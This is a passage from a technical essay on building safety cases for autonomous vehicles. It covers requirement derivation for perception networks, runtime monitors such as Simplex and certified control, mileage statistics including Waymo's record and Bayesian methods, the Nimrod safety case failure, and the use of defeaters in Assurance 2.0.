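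The pilots also watch for the signs, so a failed warning counts as a minor problem, and the target for the whole warning function is one failure in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree allocates part of that failure rate to missed signs. After allowing for the average number of signs per flight, Pai calculates a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more. If *p* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then

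*P*(sign missed) = Σ C(12, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of 12. The result reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which brings it down to about 5 in 100,000. Checking the miss rate to within 0.012, half the gap between the two values, takes at least 26,393 independent test images if the chance of a larger error is to stay below one in 1,000.

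This is progress, because a reviewer can now trace where the 0.1 comes from. But the network has to achieve surprisingly little, because most of the safety comes from the assumption that its misses are independent. Under that assumption, the network can miss one image in ten and the system still detects about 99.995% of signs. Even if the target were 2,000 times stricter, at one missed sign in 10 million, the permitted miss rate per image would only drop from about 12% to about 4%.

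Pai acknowledges that they are not, since the 12 images show the same sign from the same camera. He says he uses the assumption only to set the requirement, and that engineers must verify the system with realistic sequences of images. He also argues that the requirement meets the safety target "by construction".

The second claim goes too far. Suppose mud or faded paint makes one sign in 1,000 permanently unrecognisable to the network. The network can still meet the limit of one miss in ten images, but the system will miss at least 10 signs in 10,000, five times the target. The defence works only if the team does the verification Pai calls for and counts whole approaches to a sign. With a miss rate of 0.1 per image, random misses use up a quarter of the target, which leaves room for about 1.5 permanently missed signs in 10,000. Confirming with 95% confidence that the rate of such signs is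 no higher would take around 20,000 approaches to different signs without a failure. The 26,393 images must also be independent, so 12 images of the same sign can't be counted as 12 separate tests.

Pai leaves false alarms for later work and says the requirements are too optimistic without them. A false alarm would make the shuttle brake suddenly with passengers on board, so its team would need a second derivation to cover false alarms.

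### When one network does all the driving

All of this assumes that a component has its own task, such as finding pedestrians. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images directly into steering and speed. It may never produce a list of pedestrians, in which case engineers can't measure a miss rate or use a fault tree to assign pedestrian detection a share of the target. The shuttle's claims about detecting, planning and braking would merge into a single claim that the shuttle drives safely.

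A safety argument can still have branches, but they can't correspond to parts of the machine. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the argument by function and situation instead. The paper is about SimLingo, a research system that drives in a simulator, takes instructions in ordinary language and comments on what it is doing. VLA stands for vision, language and action, which are combined in one model.

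Letting a car take instructions creates a new hazard. An instruction to reverse is harmless in an empty car park but could kill a pedestrian standing behind the car. Yu and colleagues therefore offer two argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They split the claims in these patterns by what the car is doing, using a list of nine situations that includes crossing a junction, overtaking and reversing. They also extend the usual hazard analysis with "safe events", which record what should happen when the system follows a harmless instruction.

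The patterns make clear what to test, but a list of situations is weaker than a list of parts. Engineers can check whether they have included every part of a machine, but nobody can list everything that happens on a road. The branches also aren't separate, because the same network handles all nine situations. Retraining it to overtake better may change how it reverses, so the team would have to repeat the tests for every branch. Situations can also combine, as when a pedestrian steps out while the car is overtaking and the passenger is telling it to hurry.

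SimLingo's commentary cannot replace the missing pedestrian list. If the system outputs that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, that sentence comes from the same model as the driving, and someone would have to show that the pedestrian caused the slowdown.

Chen and colleagues organize the safety argument around the developer's work, with three main branches for setting requirements, testing, and monitoring after release. They split each branch into steps, and each step into six factors borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement, and environment. For a learned system, the materials include the training data.

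This scheme makes the team less likely to forget an activity, and it works regardless of the network's internal design. But most of the evidence it produces is about the process. A developer could carry out every step carefully and still have a network that fails to detect people in wheelchairs. To rule that out, someone has to test the car with people in wheelchairs.

### Can behaviour alone carry the case?

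Defenders of end-to-end driving can reply that a system should be judged by whether the car stops for a pedestrian, not by whether a component drew a box around her. Human drivers get their licences without anyone examining how their brains work. Dividing a system into parts also creates problems. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the woman but discarded her earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her. SMIRK's false detections of distant children likewise show that a component's score can be a poor guide to how the whole system behaves.

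A safety case needs evidence about the whole vehicle, but whether this evidence is enough on its own depends on how quickly it would reveal a serious weakness. Suppose a fleet of ten shuttles passes 5,000 pedestrians a day, one encounter in 2,000 requires braking, and the network fails to recognise one person in 1,000. These invented figures give an average of one dangerous failure every 400 days, so a six-month trial would have about a 64% chance of ending without any.

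With a separate pedestrian detector, the same weakness could show up on the first day. The detector would miss about five of the 5,000 people, nearly all of them in no danger, and the team could find these misses by comparing its output with the laser scanner's data or with hand-made labels. The end-to-end shuttle would drive past the same five people, and its behaviour would look normal because it had no reason to brake for them.

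The developer can narrow this gap by staging encounters on a test track or in simulation, with thousands of different people stepping into the road. It can also train the network to report the pedestrians it has found, though it would then need evidence that the driving depends on those reports. Retraining is a harder problem, because the developer must start counting safe encounters again after each new version unless it can show that the old results still apply. With a single network, it cannot point to a part that stayed the same. The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks, because an examiner can assume that a new driver recognises people in unusual coats, but the developer cannot assume this of the network.

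Behavioural evidence can therefore support claims about how one version of the network handles common situations on one kind of road. It is much weaker for rare and severe situations, which are the main concern of a safety case. A developer who wants a single network to do the driving can still keep other parts outside it, such as a brake that uses the laser scanner to stop the shuttle for anything solid in its path. The safety case can then make a separate claim about the brake, and the brake's test results remain valid when the team retrains the network, as long as the shuttle's speed limit and stopping distance stay the same.

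## Can a runtime monitor make up for a component that cannot be verified?

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks another function during operation and intervenes when that function crosses a limit. A simple example is a brake that uses the laser scanner to stop the town shuttle for anything solid. The team cannot verify the neural network that drives the shuttle, so it verifies the monitor, which is much smaller and can override the network. This helps only if the monitor detects when the network is wrong and the two rarely fail at the same time.

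### Handing over in time

Most such designs follow the Simplex architecture. Engineers originally used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- A high-performance controller does the job well but comes with no guarantee of safety. It may be a neural network.
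- A safe controller does less, perhaps only braking, and is simple enough to verify.
- A monitor decides which of the two controls the machine.

According to *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021), the Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. A complex controller flies the aircraft, and a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design.

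The designer defines two sets of states to determine when the monitor must switch to the safe controller. The safe region contains every state that is acceptable in itself, such as any speed and position at which the shuttle isn't touching anything. The recovery region is smaller and contains only the states from which the safe controller can always keep the machine in the safe region. A shuttle travelling at 40 km/h five metres from a wall is still in the safe region, but it has left the recovery region because its brakes can't stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to switch before the shuttle leaves the recovery region.

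With a half-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h. If the monitor checks ten times a second, taking over at 26 metres would be too late, because the network might accelerate the shuttle between checks at, say, 1.5 metres per second squared. By the next check, the shuttle would be 1.1 metres closer to the obstacle and would need 26.8 metres to stop, so the monitor has to take over at about 28 metres.

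The safety case then needs proof of four things:

- From every state in the recovery region, the backup keeps the machine safe, even on the worst road surface in the operational design domain (ODD).
- The switch acts early enough, whatever the untrusted controller does between checks.
- The untrusted controller cannot block, delay or overwrite the switch or the backup.
- The monitor and the backup receive correct information about the machine and its surroundings.

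A better backup also restricts the network less. If the shuttle's backup could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would have to take over at 38 metres, beyond the 30 metres at which the team tested the scanner, so the shuttle could not drive at 40 km/h. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) reduce this problem for mobile robots by calculating the recovery region for the current conditions and letting the monitor choose among several verified backups. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults.

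### The aviation version

The standards body ASTM has turned this idea into a standard for aircraft, written mainly for unmanned ones. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) presents run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to the usual design-time assurance, in which the developer shows before the flight that each part meets the required level of rigour.

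F3269 adds an input manager to the three Simplex parts. This manager checks whether data are in range and consistent with other measurements before the monitor or the backup uses them. The standard also distinguishes the threshold at which the monitor must act from the outer bounds that the aircraft must never cross. If the aircraft crosses those bounds, the run-time assurance has failed.

The protection covers only the conditions in which both the monitor and the backup work:

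*covered conditions* = *monitor coverage* ∩ *recovery coverage*

If a monitor can detect a dangerous descent anywhere on its map, but the recovery climb works only above 60 knots, the aircraft has no protection at 50 knots. The designer must make sure that the system is used only where both detection and recovery work. The designer must also account for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery, and should prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly back and forth.

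One of the standard's examples is a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force has installed a version on its F-16s. The pilot is the untrusted component. The system leaves the pilot in control until impact is imminent, then has the autopilot perform a recovery manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The safety argument is based on the aircraft's height, speed and direction, so nobody has to verify how the pilot thinks.

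This approach also makes updates easier, because a developer can retrain a network without proving everything about it again, as long as the monitor and backup still cover what the new version might do. But ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to compensate for a poor design.

### What a monitor is worth

Suppose a learned component produces one unsafe output per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of unsafe outputs. If the misses are independent of what caused the unsafe output, and the backup always works, one unsafe event gets through every 100,000 hours on average. Without the monitor, the component would have to produce unsafe outputs a hundred times less often to match that rate.

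Now suppose that a fifth of the unsafe outputs have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun shining into cameras that both of them use. With *λ* as the rate of unsafe outputs, *c* as the share with a common cause and *m* as the monitor's miss rate for the others, the rate of unsafe events is

*λ* · (*c* + (1 − *c*) · *m*) = 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000208 per hour,

or one every 4,800 hours. This is about 21 times the earlier rate. Even if the monitor caught every other unsafe output, the rate would only fall to one every 5,000 hours. To keep it below twice the original figure, the team would have to reduce the common share to about 1%. As with duplicated hardware, it would gain far more from a monitor with different weaknesses than from a more accurate one with the same weaknesses.

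The 1% is also hard to confirm. The monitor would have to catch about 300 unsafe outputs without a miss for the team to be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. At one unsafe output per 1,000 hours, this would take about 300,000 hours of driving. Injecting faults is much faster, but engineers inject only the faults they have thought of, so they learn little about common causes they have overlooked.

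False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If the monitor stops a vehicle needlessly once every 100 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 15 hours a day makes 150 needless stops a day. The same fleet produces only about 15 unsafe outputs a day, so ten of every eleven stops are unnecessary. If one in 1,000 needless stops leads to a rear-end collision, they cause one collision every 100,000 hours of driving, which is as often as the monitor in the first calculation lets an unsafe output through.

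### The monitor has to see too

The F-16 system has an advantage over any road vehicle's monitor because it can locate the ground from a stored map. A shuttle's monitor needs the current positions of pedestrians. In the original Simplex design, only the controller has a verified backup, and both controllers rely on the same interpretation of the sensor data. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, a verified brake controller that relies on it will not brake for that pedestrian.

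Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of normal conditions), but they argue that a conventional car monitor with its own perception can't be all three. For example, a monitor that brakes when more than a tenth of the laser points ahead are too close misses a motorcycle that covers less than a tenth of the view. With a lower limit, it may brake for falling snow. Software that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles would solve this, but it may be too complex to verify.

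Cameras make the problem worse. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an emergency brake that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal cannot distinguish the two, and stopping for both would make the car almost unusable. A camera image contains the necessary information, but interpreting it usually takes another neural network.

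This is a serious objection to the claim that a monitor can replace verification. The replies propose either giving the monitor something easier to check or making it depend less on any one perception system.

### An easier question: Synergistic Simplex

It is easier to detect that something is in the way than to recognise what it is. An earlier design called Perception Simplex uses this. Its verified layer finds obstacles from the geometry of the laser data, without machine learning, and is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

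*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software. With invented values of 0.02 for *k* and 0.2 metres for *b*, it would be certain to detect a crouching child 0.6 metres tall only within 20 metres. With the braking figures above and no safety margin, this would limit the shuttle to 34 km/h.

Perception Simplex can respond only with a full stop, and it treats everything in view as if it were in the vehicle's path, so it may stop for a parked car in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues published in 2026, addresses this by letting the verified and learned layers exchange information in both directions.

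When the learned layer proposes an unsafe action, the verified layer sends back the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that plan is still unsafe. The proof is short because every action the vehicle takes has either passed the check or is the verified safe action. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. To meet the second assumption, the vehicle must stop waiting for a new plan before it leaves the recovery region.

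The verified layer, in turn, uses the lane boundaries that the learned layer detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally forbid a verified layer from relying on unverified outputs. To show when such reliance is acceptable, Bansal and colleagues model the software as a graph with an arrow from each function to those that depend on it. A fault spreads along each arrow with some probability.

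The verified layer may not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector it guards. If both relied on the same learned image preprocessing, for example, a single fault there could cause errors in both. The layer may use lane detection if no path in the graph connects lane detection and obstacle detection. The paper also excludes functions downstream of the detector because they would create loops, which the model cannot handle.

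The resulting guarantee is that the vehicle avoids the obstacle if a fault in obstacle detection is the only fault. If lane detection fails as well, the verified layer may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and not brake. The probability of an unsafe outcome is then

*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃,

where *f*₁ is the chance that the lane fault causes harm by itself, *f*₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the verified layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but it depends on the values. With 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability is about 0.5, compared with 0.1 for Perception Simplex and 0.91 for no monitor at all.

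How much this matters depends on how often both functions fail together. The graph treats two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other, but such functions can still fail together. In the main experiments, both outputs came from a single end-to-end network using the same camera and laser data, so glare or a gap in the training data could affect both. Failures with a shared cause like these make up the common share *c* in the calculation above.

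The main tests used the CARLA driving simulator, with ten runs per configuration. The researchers made the learned layer miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its actions from an empty road. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the unprotected system hit it every time, and both protected versions always stopped. When it was in a neighbouring lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex finished the route in only one run out of ten, compared with seven for the version that used lane information. In a different simulator, with a planner that could accept constraints, sending the missed obstacle's position back to the planner let the vehicle complete 29 of 39 runs.

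The results show that the exchange can prevent many needless stops. They are much weaker evidence for a town shuttle, because the proofs assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the CARLA tests took place in clear daylight without traffic. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, as on a highway with separated carriageways, but not for a pedestrian crossing the street.

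### Checking evidence instead of finding it

Jackson and colleagues reply to their own objection with "certified control", which relies on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The main system does the difficult perception, then selects raw laser readings that show the road is clear. The scanner digitally signs these readings so that the main system can't invent them. The monitor checks that no reading is closer than the stopping distance, that the readings span the whole lane, and that no gap between them is large enough to hide an obstacle of a given size.

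In snow, the main system omits the readings it attributes to snowflakes. If it also wrongly omits readings from a fallen branch, this leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the evidence. The researchers tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. Their monitor had 32 lines of code and the controller 2,162, including libraries. They proved by hand that the monitor's code meets its specification.

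This means the team doesn't have to verify the main perception software, but it still has to verify the scanner, the brakes and the basic control software. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and may miss a tall, thin pole. Clear readings show only that the road is empty now, and a child could step into it a moment later. The main system must also be able to produce evidence for its decisions, which is a problem for an end-to-end network.

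### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

Instead of checking the network's output, a monitor can check whether its input resembles the data it was trained on. This is called out-of-distribution detection. A network trained in summer may be unreliable in a snowstorm, and a detector could warn of this before the network makes a mistake. The main techniques differ in how they measure unfamiliarity:

- Confidence: the detector looks at how strongly the network prefers its chosen answer. This is cheap, but networks can be confidently wrong. One that knows only cars, cyclists and pedestrians has to divide 100% among them even when it sees a dog.
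- Distance or density: the detector compares features of the picture with those of the training data.
- Reconstruction: a second network learns to compress and rebuild training pictures. If it rebuilds a new picture badly, the picture is probably unfamiliar. The anomaly detector in SMIRK, the published pedestrian-braking system, worked this way.
- Disagreement: several networks examine the same picture, and large differences between their answers suggest uncertainty.
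- Foundation models: a large pretrained model compares the picture with descriptions in words. This can work well, but some versions need someone to name the unexpected objects in advance.

A common distance measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

*d* = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**)),

where **x** contains the features of the new picture, **μ** their averages in the training data and **Σ** describes how they vary together. Suppose brightness and contrast usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. A picture that is two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. If it is just as bright but its contrast is two standard deviations below average, as it might be in glare, the distance is 8.9. Checking each feature separately would find the two pictures equally unusual.

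Hodge and colleagues see uses for these techniques throughout a safety case. Before release, they can reveal gaps in the training data or show that the ODD is too wide for the network, and a team can include the results in its release criteria. On the road, they can trigger a fallback, and a gradual shift in the data can show that the network and the safety case need updating. The requirement should be measurable, such as a stated detection rate at a stated false alarm rate.

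Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects wrong predictions, not unfamiliar data, because an unfamiliar input can be harmless. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings that becomes uncertain under a black one, although the colour has nothing to do with avoiding collisions. A familiar input can also be dangerous, because the network may have learned part of its training data badly.

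The hardest cases are those that differ only slightly from the training data, and Hodge and colleagues found no theoretical guarantees for many of the methods. Few of the papers they reviewed report how long detection takes, and even fewer give the worst-case time, which a safety case needs to calculate stopping distance. They also warn that 99% accuracy does not guarantee safety. At ten pictures a second, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate per picture would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Limiting false alarms to one per 100 hours would require a rate of one in 3.6 million pictures. Waiting for several alarms in a row helps, but it takes time, and false alarms may cluster, as missed pedestrians do.

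Out-of-distribution detection, alongside direct measurements of fog and ice, can support the claim that the shuttle detects when it is leaving its ODD. Out-of-distribution detection alone would be weak evidence that the network has detected every pedestrian.

### Combining imperfect monitors

Another reply to the objection is to have perception systems check one another. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor that watches the separate object lists from learned camera and laser software. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) compares the outputs of different modules, including over time, to work out which is faulty. If a pedestrian disappears from the camera's list between two images while the laser still detects something in the same place, the camera software has probably lost her. These comparisons can't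 reveal a pedestrian whom neither system ever detected, because the outputs don't disagree about her.

The example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in one of the monitor's sensors but not in its guards, which detect when the machine may leave its permitted limits. The guards need stronger assurance than the sensor, and machine learning could make them impossible to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that guards often need learned perception. They suggest reducing how much the safety case relies on any one learned monitor by using diverse systems, dividing the operational design domain into small parts, and arranging monitors in layers that end with a conventionally verified one.

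Suppose the shuttle's network mistakes a red light for green. The scanner can't detect colour, so geometric checks won't catch the error. A second network with a different camera and different training data might catch it, and a traffic light that broadcasts its state by radio would be a more independent check. If both fail, the scanner can still stop the shuttle for a car already in its path, though perhaps not for one approaching quickly from the side. The team can prove that the scanner will stop the shuttle for stationary obstacles within its range, but for a misread red light they can only estimate how often each layer fails and how often the layers fail together.

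## How much evidence is enough, and can the argument itself be trusted?

The most direct way to find out how often a vehicle fails is to drive it and count. If the chance of a fatal accident in any one mile is *R*, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *R*, a developer has to drive so far that a vehicle with that rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

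(1 − *R*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*R*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this to American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer is 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, the developer needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it is safer. If the car is only 5% safer, this rises to 215 billion. The human death rate used for comparison also changes, and fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. More common events take far fewer miles to test. Human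 drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a developer could show that a car matches that rate with 3.9 million miles free of injuries.

In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman called the RAND paper dated because researchers have since found more reasons why such a calculation may not show that a vehicle is acceptably safe. One weakness is that the formula assumes the vehicle and the roads don't change.

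### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure, but this does not settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and its benchmark is a national average for all roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the areas it serves, and acknowledges that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

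The results for more common crashes are strong. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate. Even allowing for chance, this suggests a reduction of at least 85%. Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the regulator, and it publishes the data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

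Rare faults hardly affect such totals. If a dangerous computer fault occurred once every 10 million miles, and the fallback injured somebody in one case out of ten, these faults would cause about three injury crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's cars were in more than 180 injury crashes from all causes over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback injures somebody in fewer than one fault in 100, the company would need about 300 faults without an injury, which would take about 3 billion miles at that rate.

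The miles also come from many versions of the software. Quartz (2026) reports a total of over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week in the spring. If each version stays on the road for six weeks, it covers about 24 million miles. Even if no one died in those miles, they would only show that the version causes fewer than 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit more than eleven times the human rate.

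Waymo pools the miles because smaller subsets have less statistical power, and it notes that researchers also pooled data on automatic emergency braking from different manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far. But if one version had tripled the injury crash rate for six weeks, it would have caused about 32 extra injury crashes, while the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

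*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* takes the stricter position that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. With conventional software, engineers may be able to use a model of how reliability has grown from version to version, though each version still needs some road tests. With learned components, data from earlier versions are probably useless because nobody can explain what changed inside the model. Waymo says its confidence in a new release comes from its safety framework and safety case, not from the pooled crash figures.

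### Adding what the team already knows

In the calculation above, 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the vehicle is safe enough. To calculate that chance, engineers need Bayesian statistics. They start with a "prior", or how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and update it with the test results. This lets them include evidence from design reviews, simulation and verified backup systems.

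But few people can justify a complete curve of probabilities, and its shape affects the answer when few or no failures have been observed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) notes that one standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to failure rates near zero than a flat curve does, so engineers who use it may unintentionally favour a safe result.

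Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which the assessor states a confidence *θ* that the vehicle meets its engineering goal *ε*, and a lower limit on the failure rate that any vehicle could achieve. Many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim after the test.

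When the test has no failures, this worst curve has two points. It puts *θ* exactly at the goal and all the remaining doubt just above the rate *p* that the developer wants to rule out, where clean miles take longest to remove it. For 95% confidence, the developer needs

*n* ≈ ln(19(1 − *θ*)/*θ*) / (*p* − *ε*)

The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5. Zhao and colleagues use the human death rate for *p* and a goal 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident before the road test that the vehicle meets the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

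The required mileage also depends heavily on the prior. At 50% prior confidence, it is about 273 million miles, practically the same as RAND's figure. At 95%, it is zero, because the assessor was already as confident as the claim requires. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing *θ* on how often similar systems with similar verification turned out to be free of safety faults, but this history is short for driverless cars.

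The method is not always more lenient than the usual priors. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe such a claim. In one example with a single death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with about 1 billion under the usual priors.

### How much an old version's record counts

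Zhao and colleagues extend the method to software updates. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim above. The assessor now has to say how confident she is that version B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse | Clean miles that B still needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor has a 1% doubt that B is no worse than A, B needs 19 million miles to offset it. With a 20% doubt, B needs more than the 69 million miles A needed from the beginning. This is because A's figure relied on 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal, while for B the assessor has only the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than A.

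The same method works when the surroundings change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has a record from autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. It combines the old evidence with the belief that the new conditions are at least as safe. For the town shuttle, that belief might be false if more children play outside in summer.

A company can also limit how many people depend on its safety assessment being right. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe "confidence bootstrapping", in which a fleet grows in stages. At each stage, the company only has to predict safe operation for a limited period, and the miles from that period support the next prediction. In the first stage, the company still puts people at risk based mainly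 on the prior.

### The Nimrod safety case

A prior confidence of 90%, or a belief that the new version is no worse, has to come from somebody's judgement of the design and the tests. A safety case records that judgement, so a biased case will also bias the statistics.

The best-known example is an RAF Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably reached a hot-air duct. The year before the accident, the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft that was meant to find dangers of this kind.

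Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people writing it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. When BAE Systems presented its part as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without reading BAE's reports.

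The mistake about the 30 years is closely related to the problem with miles. A long record provides little evidence about a danger that needs a rare combination of events, and the authors used it as a reason not to look for such a danger.

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, sees this as a weakness of the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

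Defenders of safety cases can rightly point out that Haddon-Cave described a badly made one, and that he recommended improving safety cases rather than abolishing them. But a method also has to work for people under time and budget pressure. Leveson's criticism is hard to dismiss because the top claim of a safety case states the conclusion before the work begins.

### Defeaters and independent reviewers

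One response is to include doubts in the argument as defeaters. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. Claim F2.2 in the shuttle's safety case is that the laser scanner can detect a child-sized obstacle beyond the stopping distance. A reviewer might object that a child sitting on the road is lower than the test dummy, so the claim may be false. Another might point out that the engineers tested a new scanner, whereas the ones in service have a year of scratches. For each defeater, the team has to answer it, change the design, or record that it accepts the remaining risk.

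Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed from the older scheme of claims, arguments and evidence. Its users look for reasons to reject a claim and try to eliminate them. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. Assurance 2.0 also limits an argument to five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, for example by replacing "stops safely" with "stops within 26 metres".
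- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones.
- Calculation derives a claim from numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test or an analysis.

Each step in the argument needs a "side claim" to justify it. If the team splits the claim "the shuttle handles camera faults" into claims about dead, frozen and blurred pictures, the side claim is that there are no other kinds of camera fault. A reviewer can then look for a counterexample, such as a camera that has been knocked a few degrees to the left but still sends sharp, current pictures.

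The 2025 framework by Chen and colleagues applies Assurance 2.0 to self-driving vehicles, with an end-to-end system as the case study. One of its authors works at Wayve, which develops such systems. Chen and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way of splitting up claims, so two teams might leave out different things. They propose splitting claims up using three development phases and six factors from factory quality control. Engineers enter the claims, evidence and possible defeaters in Excel templates, and software can then draw the diagrams. This should save time when the system changes often, since a large argument is slow to redraw by hand.

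Chen and colleagues want the claims to be mutually exclusive, but a real problem may fall under several of them. If the people labelling the training pictures overlook wheelchair users, the problem concerns people, materials and measurement at once, and each group may expect another to deal with it. Chen and colleagues also list the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among Assurance 2.0's remaining limitations.

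The people who write a safety case may well choose defeaters that they can answer, so someone else has to review it too. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but that may not be enough, since the Nimrod also had an independent adviser. A company could test its reviewers by planting mistakes, much as engineers test a monitor by injecting faults. Suppose it plants ten mistakes in a copy of the safety case, and the reviewers find six of them along with 12 real mistakes. If they find real mistakes at the same 60% rate, there are about 20 in total, and roughly eight remain. Real mistakes are probably harder to find than planted ones, so this estimate is probably too low.

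### Can a number express confidence in the argument?

Some researchers want to calculate confidence in the top claim from the confidence in each claim below it, but this is difficult. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in three of the four claims about the shuttle's camera and 20% confident in the fourth. The average is 79%, which is too high because the shuttle needs all four claims to be true. Multiplying gives about 19%, which is more sensible. But the product also depends on how finely the argument is divided. Four claims with 95% confidence each give 81%, while splitting each claim into five smaller ones with 95% each gives 36% for the same shuttle.

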